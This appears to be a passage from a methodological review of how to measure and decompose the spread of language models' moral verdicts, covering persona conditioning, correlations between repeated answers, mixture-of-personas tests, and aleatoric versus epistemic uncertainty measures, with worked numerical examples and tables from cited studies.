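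Asking for a series also changed the answers. On a test of common sense, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when asked for a series. When the series began with five answers Llama had given separately, accuracy returned to 78%. A researcher who asks about the promise ten times in a row may therefore be studying a different split from the original 60/40. The prompt in this study asked for repeated answers and showed a sample series with mixed letters, so the results don't show how much a model would copy its earlier answers in a normal conversation.

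Reasoning before the verdict could create a different problem by entrenching the model's starting view. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures this "belief entrenchment" by testing whether a model's starting view predicts the direction in which that view then changes. If only new evidence changed the view, the starting view wouldn't predict the direction. A model that leans slightly towards "permissible" might write reasons that strengthen the lean, and then look like a confident speaker by the time it gives a verdict.

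### High correlations without a conversation

A model's repeated judgments can be highly correlated even when they aren't part of the same conversation. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models on whether the answer to a reasoning problem was correct. Each model judged each item ten times under each of three prompts. On the set of items where half the answers were correct, the correlation between two judgments of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt.

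These correlations arise because the items differ. A model accepts some wrong answers nearly every time and rejects others nearly every time, even though each judgment is a separate sample. Pooling verdicts on different moral questions creates the same false correlation. Shuffling each question's verdicts between conversations avoids this because it leaves the split of verdicts on each question unchanged.

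Zhang and Martinez also show how little repetition can add. If N judgments have a correlation of ρ, they contain as much information about the average as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent judgments. In their data, ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. If answers within a conversation were this strongly correlated, asking about the promise ten times in each would help to measure the correlation, but would barely improve the estimate of the 60/40 split. That would take more conversations.

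Zhang and Martinez's statistical model could also be applied to conversations. It has two classes, whose members vary around the class average according to a beta distribution. For moral verdicts, the classes could be lenient and strict speakers, with some variation within each class. Because the amount of variation is unknown, three answers per conversation are no longer enough. They prove that five are enough in almost all cases, while four sometimes leave two solutions. The method fails when all the answers within each conversation are the same, because the repeated answers then add no information.

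### Speakers who drift

A model may stop playing the same speaker during a conversation, even when the prompt describes that speaker. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, had models play patients, students and chat partners. The models often became inconsistent despite a reminder of the role at every step. The paper cites earlier work in which a simulated patient with depression became cheerful after a single turn.

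Abdulhai and colleagues used another model to score whether each line was consistent with the character's description and with earlier lines, and whether answers inferred from the dialogue still fitted the character. Training on these scores reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. Persistence therefore depends partly on training, so models can differ in it for reasons unrelated to whether they simulate many people.

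The comparison with earlier lines marks a line as inconsistent if it contradicts any one of them. If each pair of lines has an independent 2% chance of conflicting, a line with ten predecessors has an 18% chance of being marked inconsistent. Scores can therefore fall as a conversation gets longer, even if the speaker hasn't changed. And a model that keeps repeating itself would score well.

An unnamed speaker might drift even faster, since the prompt contains no description to keep it consistent. An experiment on moral verdicts should therefore vary the number of turns between questions. If the correlation between answers is 0.5 for neighbouring questions and close to zero for questions ten turns apart, the model may be simulating speakers who don't persist through the conversation, although copying from recent text would produce the same decline.

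### Do values fit together as they do in people?

The closest large test of persistence measured values instead of moral verdicts. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) gave six models a questionnaire with 57 descriptions of people, three for each of 19 values. One described someone who finds it important to care for those close to them. The model rated how similar it was to each person, answering the whole questionnaire in one context. The researchers repeated this 300 times for each type of prompt.

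In people, some values go together and others conflict. People who care a lot about independence also tend to care about novelty, and they tend to care less about conformity. Rozen and colleagues turned the correlations into a map that places related values close together, and compared it with a map based on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The table gives the mismatch between the two maps at temperature 0.7, where lower figures mean a closer match to people.

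| Model | No speaker named | Answer as a named person | Answer as someone with a stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

With no speaker named (first column), the models tended either to give nearly the same answers in every conversation or to answer inconsistently on items about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that standard prompting does not produce a population of human-like personas. These results are evidence against persistent simulated speakers in these assistants, at least on questions about values. The evidence is weaker for models whose answers hardly varied between conversations, because the correlations then rest on very small differences. The results are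 also weak evidence about base models, since GPT-4, Gemini Pro and the Llama models had all been post-trained.

The last column shows that the models could produce human-like combinations of values when the prompt gave them a value to start from. When told to answer as someone who cares about a particular value, they also rated its neighbours on the map higher and values on the opposite side lower. But the researchers had created these differences between conversations through their prompts. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports a similarly human-like structure in newer models, including GPT-OSS-120B, when they were also prompted with values.

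The model may have produced these patterns partly by copying its earlier ratings, which were in its context as it filled in the questionnaire. Rozen and colleagues also presented the items one at a time to the two Llama models and got broadly similar results for stated values, with mismatches of 0.14–0.18. But the models could still copy earlier answers if those stayed in the context. Asking each item in a separate copy of the conversation would prevent this.

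### Tests on moral questions

No published study appears to have compared moral verdicts within and between conversations in this way. In related work, *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tested how reliably models apply a stated school of moral thought to closely related versions of the same scenario. In the most extreme setting, their verdicts were inconsistent 78% of the time. The study used only a few scenarios and presented them in separate prompts, so it did not test whether the same speaker persists through a conversation.

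That result affects how low a correlation we should expect. Even if one speaker with one theory persists through a conversation, the verdicts may not match if the model applies the theory unreliably. A researcher could measure the effect of this unreliability by telling the model to judge by consequences in 60% of conversations and to treat promises and honesty as binding in the rest. If the verdicts on the promise and the lie then match only 80% of the time, a 78% match without instructions would be close to the highest that persistent speakers could produce.

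## What changes when the model is told whose view to give?

To find out how much of a spread comes from differences between speakers, a researcher can specify the speakers in the prompt. In this method, called persona conditioning, the prompt describes a person, such as a retired judge or a 20-year-old student in Brazil, and asks the model to answer as that person. The researcher no longer has to infer hidden speakers from patterns in the answers, and can ask each persona about the promise as many times as needed, in a new conversation each time.

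### Splitting the spread

Code "permissible" as 1 and "wrong" as 0. By the law of total variance,

total variance = average variance within personas + variance between persona means

The same identity applied to hidden speakers, but there each conversation gave one answer, so only the total was observable. With named personas, both terms on the right are measurable. The table gives them for three sets of ten personas, and each set has a pooled split of 60/40.

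| Ten personas | Average variance within personas | Variance between persona means |
|---|---|---|
| All say "permissible" 60% of the time | 0.24 | 0 |
| Five say it 80% of the time, five 40% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Six always say it, four never do | 0 | 0.24 |

In the middle row, the two groups favour opposite verdicts, yet five-sixths of the variance is within personas. Personas can therefore disagree with each other even when most of the variance is within personas.

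Small samples inflate the observed variance between personas. If all ten personas have the same 60% chance of saying "permissible" and each answers ten times, their averages will still differ by chance, with a variance of 0.24 / 10 = 0.024. The researcher has to subtract this amount, a tenth of the total variance, from the observed variance between personas.

The split also depends on which personas the researcher chose. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in models' descriptions of themselves and 89.5% of the variance in observers' ratings, while differences between repeated conversations accounted for about 7%. But the study prompted the models to express a persona at different intensities, which built in a large difference between conditions, and a hundred similar personas would have accounted for a much smaller share of the variance.

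### A moral questionnaire with 100 personas

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) measured both parts of the split with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Its 30 items cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half ask how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong, and half ask how much the respondent agrees with a moral statement, all on a scale from 0 to 5. Fifteen post-trained models answered each item ten times as each of 100 personas, in separate requests at temperature 0.1.

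Costa and colleagues work with standard deviations, the square roots of variances. They define two quantities:

robustness R = 1 / (average standard deviation within a persona)

susceptibility S = average, over items, of the standard deviation between persona means

A model with high robustness gives similar ratings each time it plays the same persona, and a model with high susceptibility changes its ratings a lot between personas. The table converts R back into a standard deviation, so both columns are in points on the questionnaire's scale.

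| Model | Robustness R | Standard deviation within a persona | Standard deviation between personas (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Robustness, or how consistently a model repeats its ratings as the same persona, differed by a factor of 33 across the 15 models. Susceptibility, or how far a model's ratings move between personas, differed only by a factor of 1.6. The correlation between them was −0.03, so one does not predict the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever changed a rating when asked again as the same persona, but its ratings moved about as far between personas as those of most other models.

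Squaring the standard deviations gives a rough variance split. Differences between personas make up about 84% of the variance for DeepSeek V3, 90% for Llama 4 Scout and over 99% for the first three models in the table. (Squaring an average standard deviation understates the average variance if a few items vary much more than the rest, so the true shares may be somewhat different.)

The low temperature produces much of the apparent support these shares give for a crowd of confident speakers. If a persona's rating splits 60/40 between 3 and 4 at temperature 1, it will split about 98/2 at temperature 0.1, and its variance will fall by 93%. Costa and colleagues used token probabilities from five OpenAI models to examine other temperatures. Robustness fell rapidly as the temperature rose, while susceptibility changed much less. At temperature 1, more of the variance would therefore be within personas.

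Costa and colleagues attribute robustness to post-training, because the company that made a model explains 96% of the differences in the logarithm of robustness, while the model's size explains none. They attribute susceptibility to pretraining, because it varies little and the company's share of the differences, 54%, was not statistically significant. However, 15 models in six families are too few to rule out a real effect. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not compare any base model with its post-trained version. The questionnaire also measures general values, and two people who rate fairness equally may still disagree about a particular promise.

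### Which traits move verdicts

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) used 131 relationship dilemmas from Reddit. They chose dilemmas on which people's judgments were evenly balanced, averaging 3 on a scale of blame from 1 (strongly the poster) to 5 (strongly the others). They built 500 personas by combining age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Given these personas, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B rated the dilemmas on the same scale.

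Political ideology and personality affected the ratings most. With GPT-4o, libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas blamed the author most. Open and agreeable personas were more lenient, and conscientious ones were harsher. Age, gender and country had smaller effects, and social class had no significant effect.

Every group of personas nevertheless averaged below 3 with GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, as did the same models without personas (2.86 for GPT-4o). Personas changed how much the models blamed the author, but not whom they blamed more. Differences like these may account for very little of a spread. If half of the personas called the broken promise permissible 65% of the time and the other half 55%, the difference would be highly statistically significant with enough answers, but it would make up only 1% of the variance in the overall 60/40 split.

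Averages also don't show how much each persona's answers vary. The human average of 3 came from people who blamed different parties. A persona could average 3 by choosing 3 every time or by choosing 1 and 5 equally often, and only the second would produce spread.

Liu and colleagues then paired personas that disagreed and had them argue for up to five rounds, with a new rating after each turn. Libertarian personas reached agreement most often, and authoritarian ones less often and more slowly. The models' confidence, measured by token probabilities, tended to rise during the debates. This rise can hide an initial split, as reasoning before a verdict can, so researchers should measure the spread before the debate begins.

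### Two ways to match human ambiguity

Two models can match the same divided population through different terms of the variance formula. In *Staying with the Uncertainty*, Greco, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user with an ethical dilemma and another play a moral adviser. The simulated user filled in a questionnaire before and after the conversation. Greco and colleagues report that open models matched human ambiguity because their personas diverged from one another, while closed models matched it because each persona hedged. In the promise example, the open pattern would resemble the last row of the first table, and the closed pattern the first row.

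A persona that hedges might say "permissible" in some conversations and "wrong" in others, or it might say "it depends" every time. Only the first kind of hedging adds to the variance. The pattern seems to be reversed in the questionnaire study, where the open DeepSeek and Llama models varied a lot within personas and the closed Claude, GPT and Gemini models varied less (the closed Grok models were an exception). The two findings are compatible if closed models hedge by consistently giving the same moderate answer. The tasks were also very different, so the disagreement may have other causes.

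The form of the persona also mattered. Greco and colleagues found that declarative personas better captured the diversity of people's initial positions, while narrative personas produced more realistic changes of opinion.

Instructions can also create hedging. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) prompts GPT-5-mini for a persona's probabilities on a four-point scale, with instructions not to assume that the persona always gives the same answer and to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 in all but extreme cases. This may be a sensible way to predict people, but any uncertainty found within those personas would be a result of the instructions.

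Without such instructions, personas often answer consistently. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), five personas answered 20 opinion questions 50 times each. With a standard persona prompt, the answer was the same all 50 times for 57% of the persona-question pairs. Yet the pooled answers were far from those of real survey respondents, so a set of consistent personas does not necessarily reproduce the range of opinion in a real population.

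On some tasks, personas barely change a model's answers. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked models how likely various conclusions were, with a different persona for each of 30 answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost identical ratings across personas, although people's ratings varied, so both terms of the variance split were close to zero. Since some models' moral ratings do change with the persona, a researcher should measure the effect of personas separately for each model and type of question.

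### The same persona in different models

A persona description leaves a lot for the model to fill in. Two models asked to answer as the same retired judge may give quite different views on promises, so an experiment with one model can't separate the persona's effect from the model's. Giving every persona to every model solves this.

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, rotated personas among five open models in a simulated social network. They took the personas from the profiles and posts of AI accounts on Moltbook, a real network for AI agents. They measured how many comments each agent's posts attracted, so the results concern popularity, not moral verdicts.

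| Models in the network | Variance explained by the model | Variance explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

The same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss-20b ran it and 8.9 when Magistral-Small did. A classifier using only word choice identified the model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time, though the persona result was still 14 times better than chance. When Roytburg and Ippolito tested their estimates on data they had not used for fitting, the persona's share in the four-model networks was −7%, which means that knowing the persona made the predictions worse than guessing the average.

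The rise in the model's share may partly reflect which models were included. Every four-model network had both gpt-oss, which attracted the most comments, and Magistral, which attracted the fewest, while most two-model networks lacked at least one of them. Still, the study shows that a model's own habits can persist when it plays a persona.

For the promise, the same rotation would split the variance into differences between models, differences between personas, differences in how models interpret the same persona, and variation between repeats. This calculation is already possible for the questionnaire, because Costa and colleagues have published ratings for every combination of model, persona and item, except for a few personas that some models refused to play.

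### Stereotyped personas and backstories

Models tend to exaggerate how much a person's background determines their opinions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared personas from three model families with real respondents to three US surveys. The personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance among personas as among people.

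Exaggerating the differences between groups inflates the variance between personas. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another would call a broken promise permissible. If the groups are of equal size, the public splits 60/40, and the difference between groups accounts for about 4% of the variance. A model that exaggerates the groups to 80% and 40% still gets 60/40, but the difference now accounts for about 17% of the variance. The model's overall split would match the public's exactly, even though it had made each group too uniform.

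Some people also hold views that their background makes unlikely, such as a strict traditionalist who thinks this particular promise can be broken. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) calls this persona incongruity, meaning that the model assigns a low probability to the person's real answer. A short list of traits does little to raise that probability.

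A common remedy replaces the list with a backstory, a first-person account of someone's life. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) had language models write about 10,000 backstories in reply to open prompts such as "Tell me about yourself". They used base models because post-trained ones gave short, evasive and vague replies. A backstory may not mention its narrator's age or income, so the researchers questioned the model about each narrator several times and recorded the probabilities of the answers. They then matched narrators to real survey respondents by multiplying the probabilities that a narrator had each of a respondent's traits. Compared with earlier persona prompts, backstories brought the distribution of answers up to 18% closer to that of human respondents on three Pew surveys and improved measures of consistency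 by up to 27%.

Bang and colleagues are less favourable. They found that backstories, higher temperatures and instructions to be diverse all weakened the excessive correlations, but did so by making the answers more random. Random answers reduce correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of answer 1 × reliability of answer 2)

Here reliability is the correlation between a persona's answers when the researcher asks the same question twice. Suppose people's verdicts on the promise and the kind lie correlate at 0.3, and stereotyped personas' verdicts correlate at 0.6. If a backstory lowers the reliability of both answers from 1 to 0.5, the personas' observed correlation falls to 0.3. This would match the human figure, but only because each persona had become less consistent. With Qwen, these remedies reduced reliability over a simulated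 ten-day gap to 33–59% of the human level.

Bang and colleagues' alternative gives each persona a level of political engagement, a set of value priorities and some opinions that differ from its party's. These differences are larger for less engaged personas. When the researchers compared methods at the same human-level reliability, this one had the smallest error in correlations in all six combinations of model and survey, but its errors were still larger than those between samples of real people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions may also fail to capture particular individuals.

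### Rebuilding the default answers from personas

Persona prompts show which people a model can imitate, but not whether it imitates any of them when the prompt names nobody. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the answer without a persona as the model's default response and the persona's attributes as information that lets the model depart from it, which suggests a single default speaker. An undecided assistant that follows instructions well would give a strict verdict as a judge and a lenient one as a student. A model that simulates a crowd by default would change its verdicts with the persona too, so a large variance between personas is poor evidence for either indecision or simulated disagreement.

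A better test is whether some mixture of personas reproduces the answers the model gives with no persona. Let p₀(k | x) be the unprompted probability of verdict k on question x, and pⱼ(k | x) the probability when the model plays persona j. The mixture account predicts that

p₀(k | x) ≈ Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(k | x)

where the weights wⱼ are at least 0 and add up to 1. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, use this formula to imitate the people who write film reviews, restaurant reviews and news articles. They choose the weights to fit human text. To test the mixture account, a researcher would choose them to fit the model's own unprompted verdicts instead.

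The researcher cannot learn much from one question. Suppose the model answers "permissible" 90% of the time when told to give a student's view and 20% when told to give a judge's. Weights of 4/7 and 3/7 then reproduce a 60% default. Other weights would reproduce any default between 20% and 90%, whether or not the model simulates anyone. More questions help only if the weights stay fixed across them. On the kind lie, suppose the rates are 80% for the student and 10% for the judge. The same weights then predict 50%, so if the model's default is 60%, this mixture is wrong by ten points.

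With 100 personas there are 99 free weights, enough to fit the answers to many questions by chance. The researcher should therefore choose the weights on one set of questions and test them on others. Even a correct mixture of personas would not predict the held-out answers perfectly. If the model answers each question 100 times and the true split is 60/40, sampling error averages about four points. The mixture should also predict better than the best single persona; otherwise, one persona explains the answers at least as well.

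The weights mean little, because different sets of personas can give the same predictions. Carathéodory's theorem implies that if some mixture of personas fits the answers to m yes/no questions, a mixture of at most m + 1 of those personas fits them equally well. A weight of 30% on the judge therefore doesn't show that the model answers as a judge in 30% of unprompted conversations.

The test also has to use temperature 1, because lowering the temperature of a mixture of speakers has a different effect from lowering the temperature of each speaker. Suppose 60% of the speakers always say "permissible" and 40% always say "wrong". At temperature 0.5, each speaker's answer stays the same, so combining them still gives 60/40, but the model's one-word verdicts split 69/31. The questionnaire study used temperature 0.1, so it can't support the test. With no persona, GPT-4o Mini gave the care items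 an average of 5.00, the top of the scale, although its ratings varied when it was given different personas. Either it wasn't drawing on a broad mixture of those personas, or the low temperature had removed the less common ratings.

#### What a failed test leaves open

A mixture of speakers could fail the test because different questions bring in different speakers. In Bui and colleagues' example of film reviews, an art-house film attracts more critics and an action film more casual viewers. A base model that has learned this will weight the speakers differently depending on the prompt. But if the researcher lets these weights vary freely from question to question, the mixture can again fit almost anything.

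Bui and colleagues' solution limits this freedom. A small network calculates the weights by comparing the prompt's text with each persona's description. The researcher could train such a network on some questions and test it on the rest. This test is fairer than one with fixed weights, but it is weaker because a failure might mean only that the network had learned the wrong rule for changing the weights.

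A weighted average of the personas' rates of answering "permissible" can't fall outside the range of those rates. If every persona answers "permissible" at least 70% of the time and the model does so only 60% of the time by default, no set of weights can reproduce the default. The default must then include a speaker who isn't among the personas. That speaker might be the undecided assistant, or someone the persona prompts reduced to a stereotype.

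#### What a successful test leaves open

A good fit doesn't show that the model is simulating a crowd of people who disagree. If one of the personas is an adviser who is unsure about everything, it could receive all the weight and fit perfectly by itself. The researcher should therefore use the fitted weights to calculate how much of the variance is between personas and how much is within them, then repeat this for other weights that fit almost as well. The fit is evidence of confident speakers who disagree only if most of the variance is between personas for every set of weights.

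Answers from the same conversation provide a harder test. With the student and the judge, the mixture predicts "permissible" for both the promise and the lie in

4/7 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 3/7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%

of conversations, if the same speaker answers both questions independently. One undecided speaker with the same overall split on each question would give that pair of answers in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of them. The test needs the same protections against copying as any other comparison within a conversation, and it still can't rule out an agent torn between moral theories.

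Nobody appears to have published this reconstruction test for moral verdicts. For base models, Moon and colleagues' backstories suggest a version with no weights to fit, because a base model given an open request to describe itself produces narrators in its own default proportions. A researcher could ask 1,000 of these narrators about the promise and compare their average with the model's split when there is no backstory. If both are 60/40 and most narrators are firm, the mixture account gains support. If each narrator splits 60/40, the backstories have made no difference and the match is not evidence of a mixture. The averages could also differ merely because the people who describe their lives on request are not the people who answer questions about promises.

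## What do aleatoric and epistemic measures capture on a moral question?

Machine-learning researchers have a standard formula for dividing a spread into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin toss, which no amount of training data would let a model predict, and epistemic uncertainty with the seventh decimal place of √2, which a model could have learned. The labels depend on a choice the researcher makes before calculating anything, so we can't simply apply the formula to the promise example and read the aleatoric part as human disagreement and the epistemic part as the model's own uncertainty.

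### The decomposition

Let p be the verdict distribution under some condition, such as one particular speaker answering, and let the condition vary. Write H for entropy and E for the average over conditions. Then

H(E[p]) = E[H(p)] + I

The left side is the entropy of the pooled answers. The first term on the right, the conditional entropy, is the average entropy once the condition is fixed. The second term, I, is the mutual information between the verdict and the condition, which is the average reduction, in bits, in the verdict's entropy from knowing the condition. It is zero only if every condition gives the same distribution of verdicts.

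Here are the results for the three crowds that could each produce the 60/40 split, with the speaker as the condition.

| Speakers | Pooled entropy | Average entropy within speakers | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undecided speaker (always 0.6) | 0.971 bits | 0.971 | 0 |
| Confident speakers (60% at 1, 40% at 0) | 0.971 bits | 0 | 0.971 |
| Leaning speakers (62.5% at 0.9, 37.5% at 0.1) | 0.971 bits | 0.469 | 0.502 |

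This is the entropy version of the variance split across personas, but the two give different shares. For the leaning speakers, differences between speakers make up 62.5% of the variance and 52% of the entropy. The formula also needs each speaker's p, so it can't recover hidden speakers from single answers.

### What the average runs over

Researchers first used the formula with models as the condition. In a deep ensemble, they train several copies of a model from different random starting points and compare the predictions. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, explain how the terms got their names. If training succeeds, every copy learns the true distribution, so the copies agree. The mutual information is then zero, and the conditional entropy is the randomness in the data, which is aleatoric uncertainty.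 If training fails, the copies learn different distributions, and their disagreement indicates a lack of knowledge, which is epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a developer could retrain the model in the promise example many times. If the model simulates confident speakers who divide 60/40, each copy would presumably learn to simulate the same crowd and split 60/40. If the model is one undecided speaker, each copy might also split 60/40. The ensemble would then have 0.971 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty in both cases. If instead 60% of the copies always answered "permissible" and the rest always answered "wrong", the verdict would depend on the random starting point, and all 0.971 bits would be epistemic.

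With other conditions, the second term measures other things.

| Condition averaged over | What the conditional entropy measures | What the mutual information measures | Usual label for the mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained models | Uncertainty of each model | Disagreement between models | Epistemic |
| Simulated people | Indecision of each person | Disagreement between people | Aleatoric |
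| Clarifications of the question | Uncertainty once the question is clear | Ambiguity of the question | Aleatoric |
| Paraphrases | Uncertainty under one wording | Sensitivity to wording | Often epistemic |
| Different scenarios | Uncertainty about each scenario | Response to the scenario | None |

Disagreement between people therefore appears in the conditional entropy when we average over retrained models, and in the mutual information when we average over simulated people. Language researchers usually call this disagreement aleatoric in both cases, because more knowledge would not make people agree. A researcher who averages over simulated people and calls a large mutual information epistemic out of habit would mistake disagreement between those people for a lack of knowledge in the model.

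With enough data, a researcher could use two conditions at once. If θ stands for the retrained copy and S for the speaker it simulates,

H(verdict) = H(verdict | S, θ) + I(verdict; S | θ) + I(verdict; θ)

The three terms measure indecision within speakers, disagreement between the speakers that one copy simulates, and disagreement between copies. Suppose two copies each simulate confident speakers, and 80% of the speakers say "permissible" in the first copy and 40% in the second. The pooled split is 60/40, and its entropy of 0.971 bits divides into terms of 0, 0.846 and 0.125 bits, respectively. An ordinary ensemble would give only the sum of the first two terms.

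Paraphrases are the most confusing case. MoralChoice's consistency score is based on this mutual information, with the form of the question as the condition, and Scherrer and colleagues treated it as inconsistency. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Uncertainty for Prompt Optimization* (2024) labels disagreement between perturbations as epistemic. That label makes sense if the aim is to improve the model, since a better model would presumably be less sensitive to wording. But sensitivity to wording doesn't show whether the model lacks moral knowledge. A model could predict exactly how people divide over the promise and still favour "permissible" whenever the question contains the word "really".

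### Dropout and the Moral Machine

*Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) applied the decomposition to moral dilemmas based on the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. It used 1,000 scenarios for each of nine dimensions, including age, species, the number of lives and whether the pedestrians were obeying the law. It tested 32 open models from six families, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The researchers began each reply with "Case" and recorded the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token.

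Confidence depended more on the model than on the dimension. Most Gemma models had strong preferences and most Llama models had weak ones, whatever the dilemma was about.

The researchers then applied dropout at rates of 5% and 10%. While a model computes an answer, dropout randomly sets some of its attention weights to zero. These weights control how much the model draws on each earlier token. Dropout is a common substitute for retraining, as Shorinwa and colleagues describe, because each random pattern of zeros acts as a slightly different model. Disagreement between patterns estimates epistemic uncertainty. In the Moral Machine scenarios, total entropy and mutual information rose as the dropout rate increased, while conditional entropy hardly changed.

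The averages in Kwon and colleagues' formulas run over scenarios, not dropout patterns, so their mutual information measures how much the choice between "1" and "2" depends on the scenario. It doesn't show that dropout exposed epistemic uncertainty about morality. If a model were certain about every scenario and chose "1" in half of them and "2" in the other half, its total entropy and mutual information would both be 1 bit.

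An example reproduces the pattern they found. Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.9 in half of the scenarios and 0.7 in the other half. The total entropy is 0.722 bits, made up of 0.675 bits of conditional entropy and 0.047 bits of mutual information. If dropout changes the 0.7 to 0.3, the total rises to 0.971 bits and the mutual information to 0.296, while the conditional entropy stays at 0.675. The model is as sure of each choice as before, but now prefers "2" in half of the scenarios. A weaker preference for the label "1" may be one cause, which researchers could check by presenting every scenario in both orders.

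Kwon and colleagues describe dropout as reducing overconfidence. Of the three quantities, only the conditional entropy measures how unsure a model is about a given dilemma, and on average it didn't rise with dropout.

A dropout rate of 10% also brought 24 of the 32 models closer to human preferences, while seven moved further away and one stayed the same. To measure this, the researchers estimated how much an attribute on each of nine dimensions, such as being young, changed a character's chance of being spared, then compared each model's nine effects with those for people. The models whose mutual information increased most tended to move furthest toward human preferences. This is unsurprising if mutual information measures how much a model's answers depend on the scenario, because a model whose answers don't depend on it has an effect of zero on every dimension. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty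 Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) describes a similar use of the measure by Sorensen and colleagues, who choose the prompt template with the highest mutual information between inputs and answers because they expect it to perform best.

To estimate epistemic uncertainty about the promise, a researcher would ask the model the same question under, say, 100 dropout patterns and average the results. If the probability of "permissible" stayed near 0.6, the mutual information would be close to zero. If it jumped between nearly 1 and nearly 0 while still averaging 0.6, the mutual information would be close to 0.971 bits. This estimate would still be rough, because dropping some of a model's attention weights is not the same as retraining it from scratch.

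### Clarifying the question

Retraining a large model many times is too expensive for most researchers. Hou and colleagues tried to imitate an ensemble by giving ChatGPT different sets of examples in the prompt, but the resulting aleatoric estimate averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. They proposed varying the question instead. For example, "Who is the president of this country?" has no single answer until someone names the country. A language model first writes several clarifications, such as that the country is the US. The main model then answers the question with each clarification attached, and the researcher applies the decomposition, conditioning on the clarifications.

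Hou and colleagues reverse the labels. They interpret mutual information as aleatoric uncertainty due to ambiguity, because it measures how much the answer depends on the clarification. They interpret the remaining entropy as epistemic, assuming that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

The method was tested on detecting ambiguous questions, using GPT-3.5, now an old model. The score was the chance that a random ambiguous question would receive a higher uncertainty estimate than a random clear one, so guessing would give 50%. On a set of factual questions, clarification scored 71.7%, compared with 54.9% for the entropy of the model's answers. Clarification's score rose to 89.8% when the clarifications came from the dataset itself, so poor clarifications caused much of the error.

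The promise question also leaves a lot out, such as whether the friend has forgotten the promise or is depending on it. Suppose the model always answers "permissible" under 60% of the clarifications and always answers "wrong" under the rest. All 0.971 bits would then come from missing facts. This could happen without indecision or disagreement, because the model might fill in different facts in different conversations, and everyone might agree on the right verdict once they knew the facts.

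On a moral question, it is hard to decide what counts as a clarification. "Your friend has forgotten about it" adds a fact, but "judge the act by its consequences alone" adds a moral premise. For the agent torn between two moral theories, factual clarifications might leave the split at 60/40, so the method would give 0.971 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Clarifications that name the theory would remove the split, so the method would instead give 0.971 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. The researcher would therefore need a rule that admits missing facts and excludes moral premises. Such a rule is not always easy to apply, because a clarification like "the promise was a serious one" might be either.

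The assumption about ambiguity is also doubtful here. People who agree on every fact may still disagree about the promise. If a model simulates such people, the method would count their disagreement as epistemic.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, object that relying on a model's answers distorts the estimate of ambiguity. A model may give the same guess under several interpretations because it lacks the knowledge to distinguish them, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer differently under two clarifications that mean the same thing, which exaggerates it. They call both effects epistemic leakage. Their alternative ignores the answers, groups clarifications by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. Across three benchmarks, it detected ambiguity slightly better than the answer-based methods (63.3% against 60.9%, on the same kind of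 score), though both figures are fairly close to guessing. It also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

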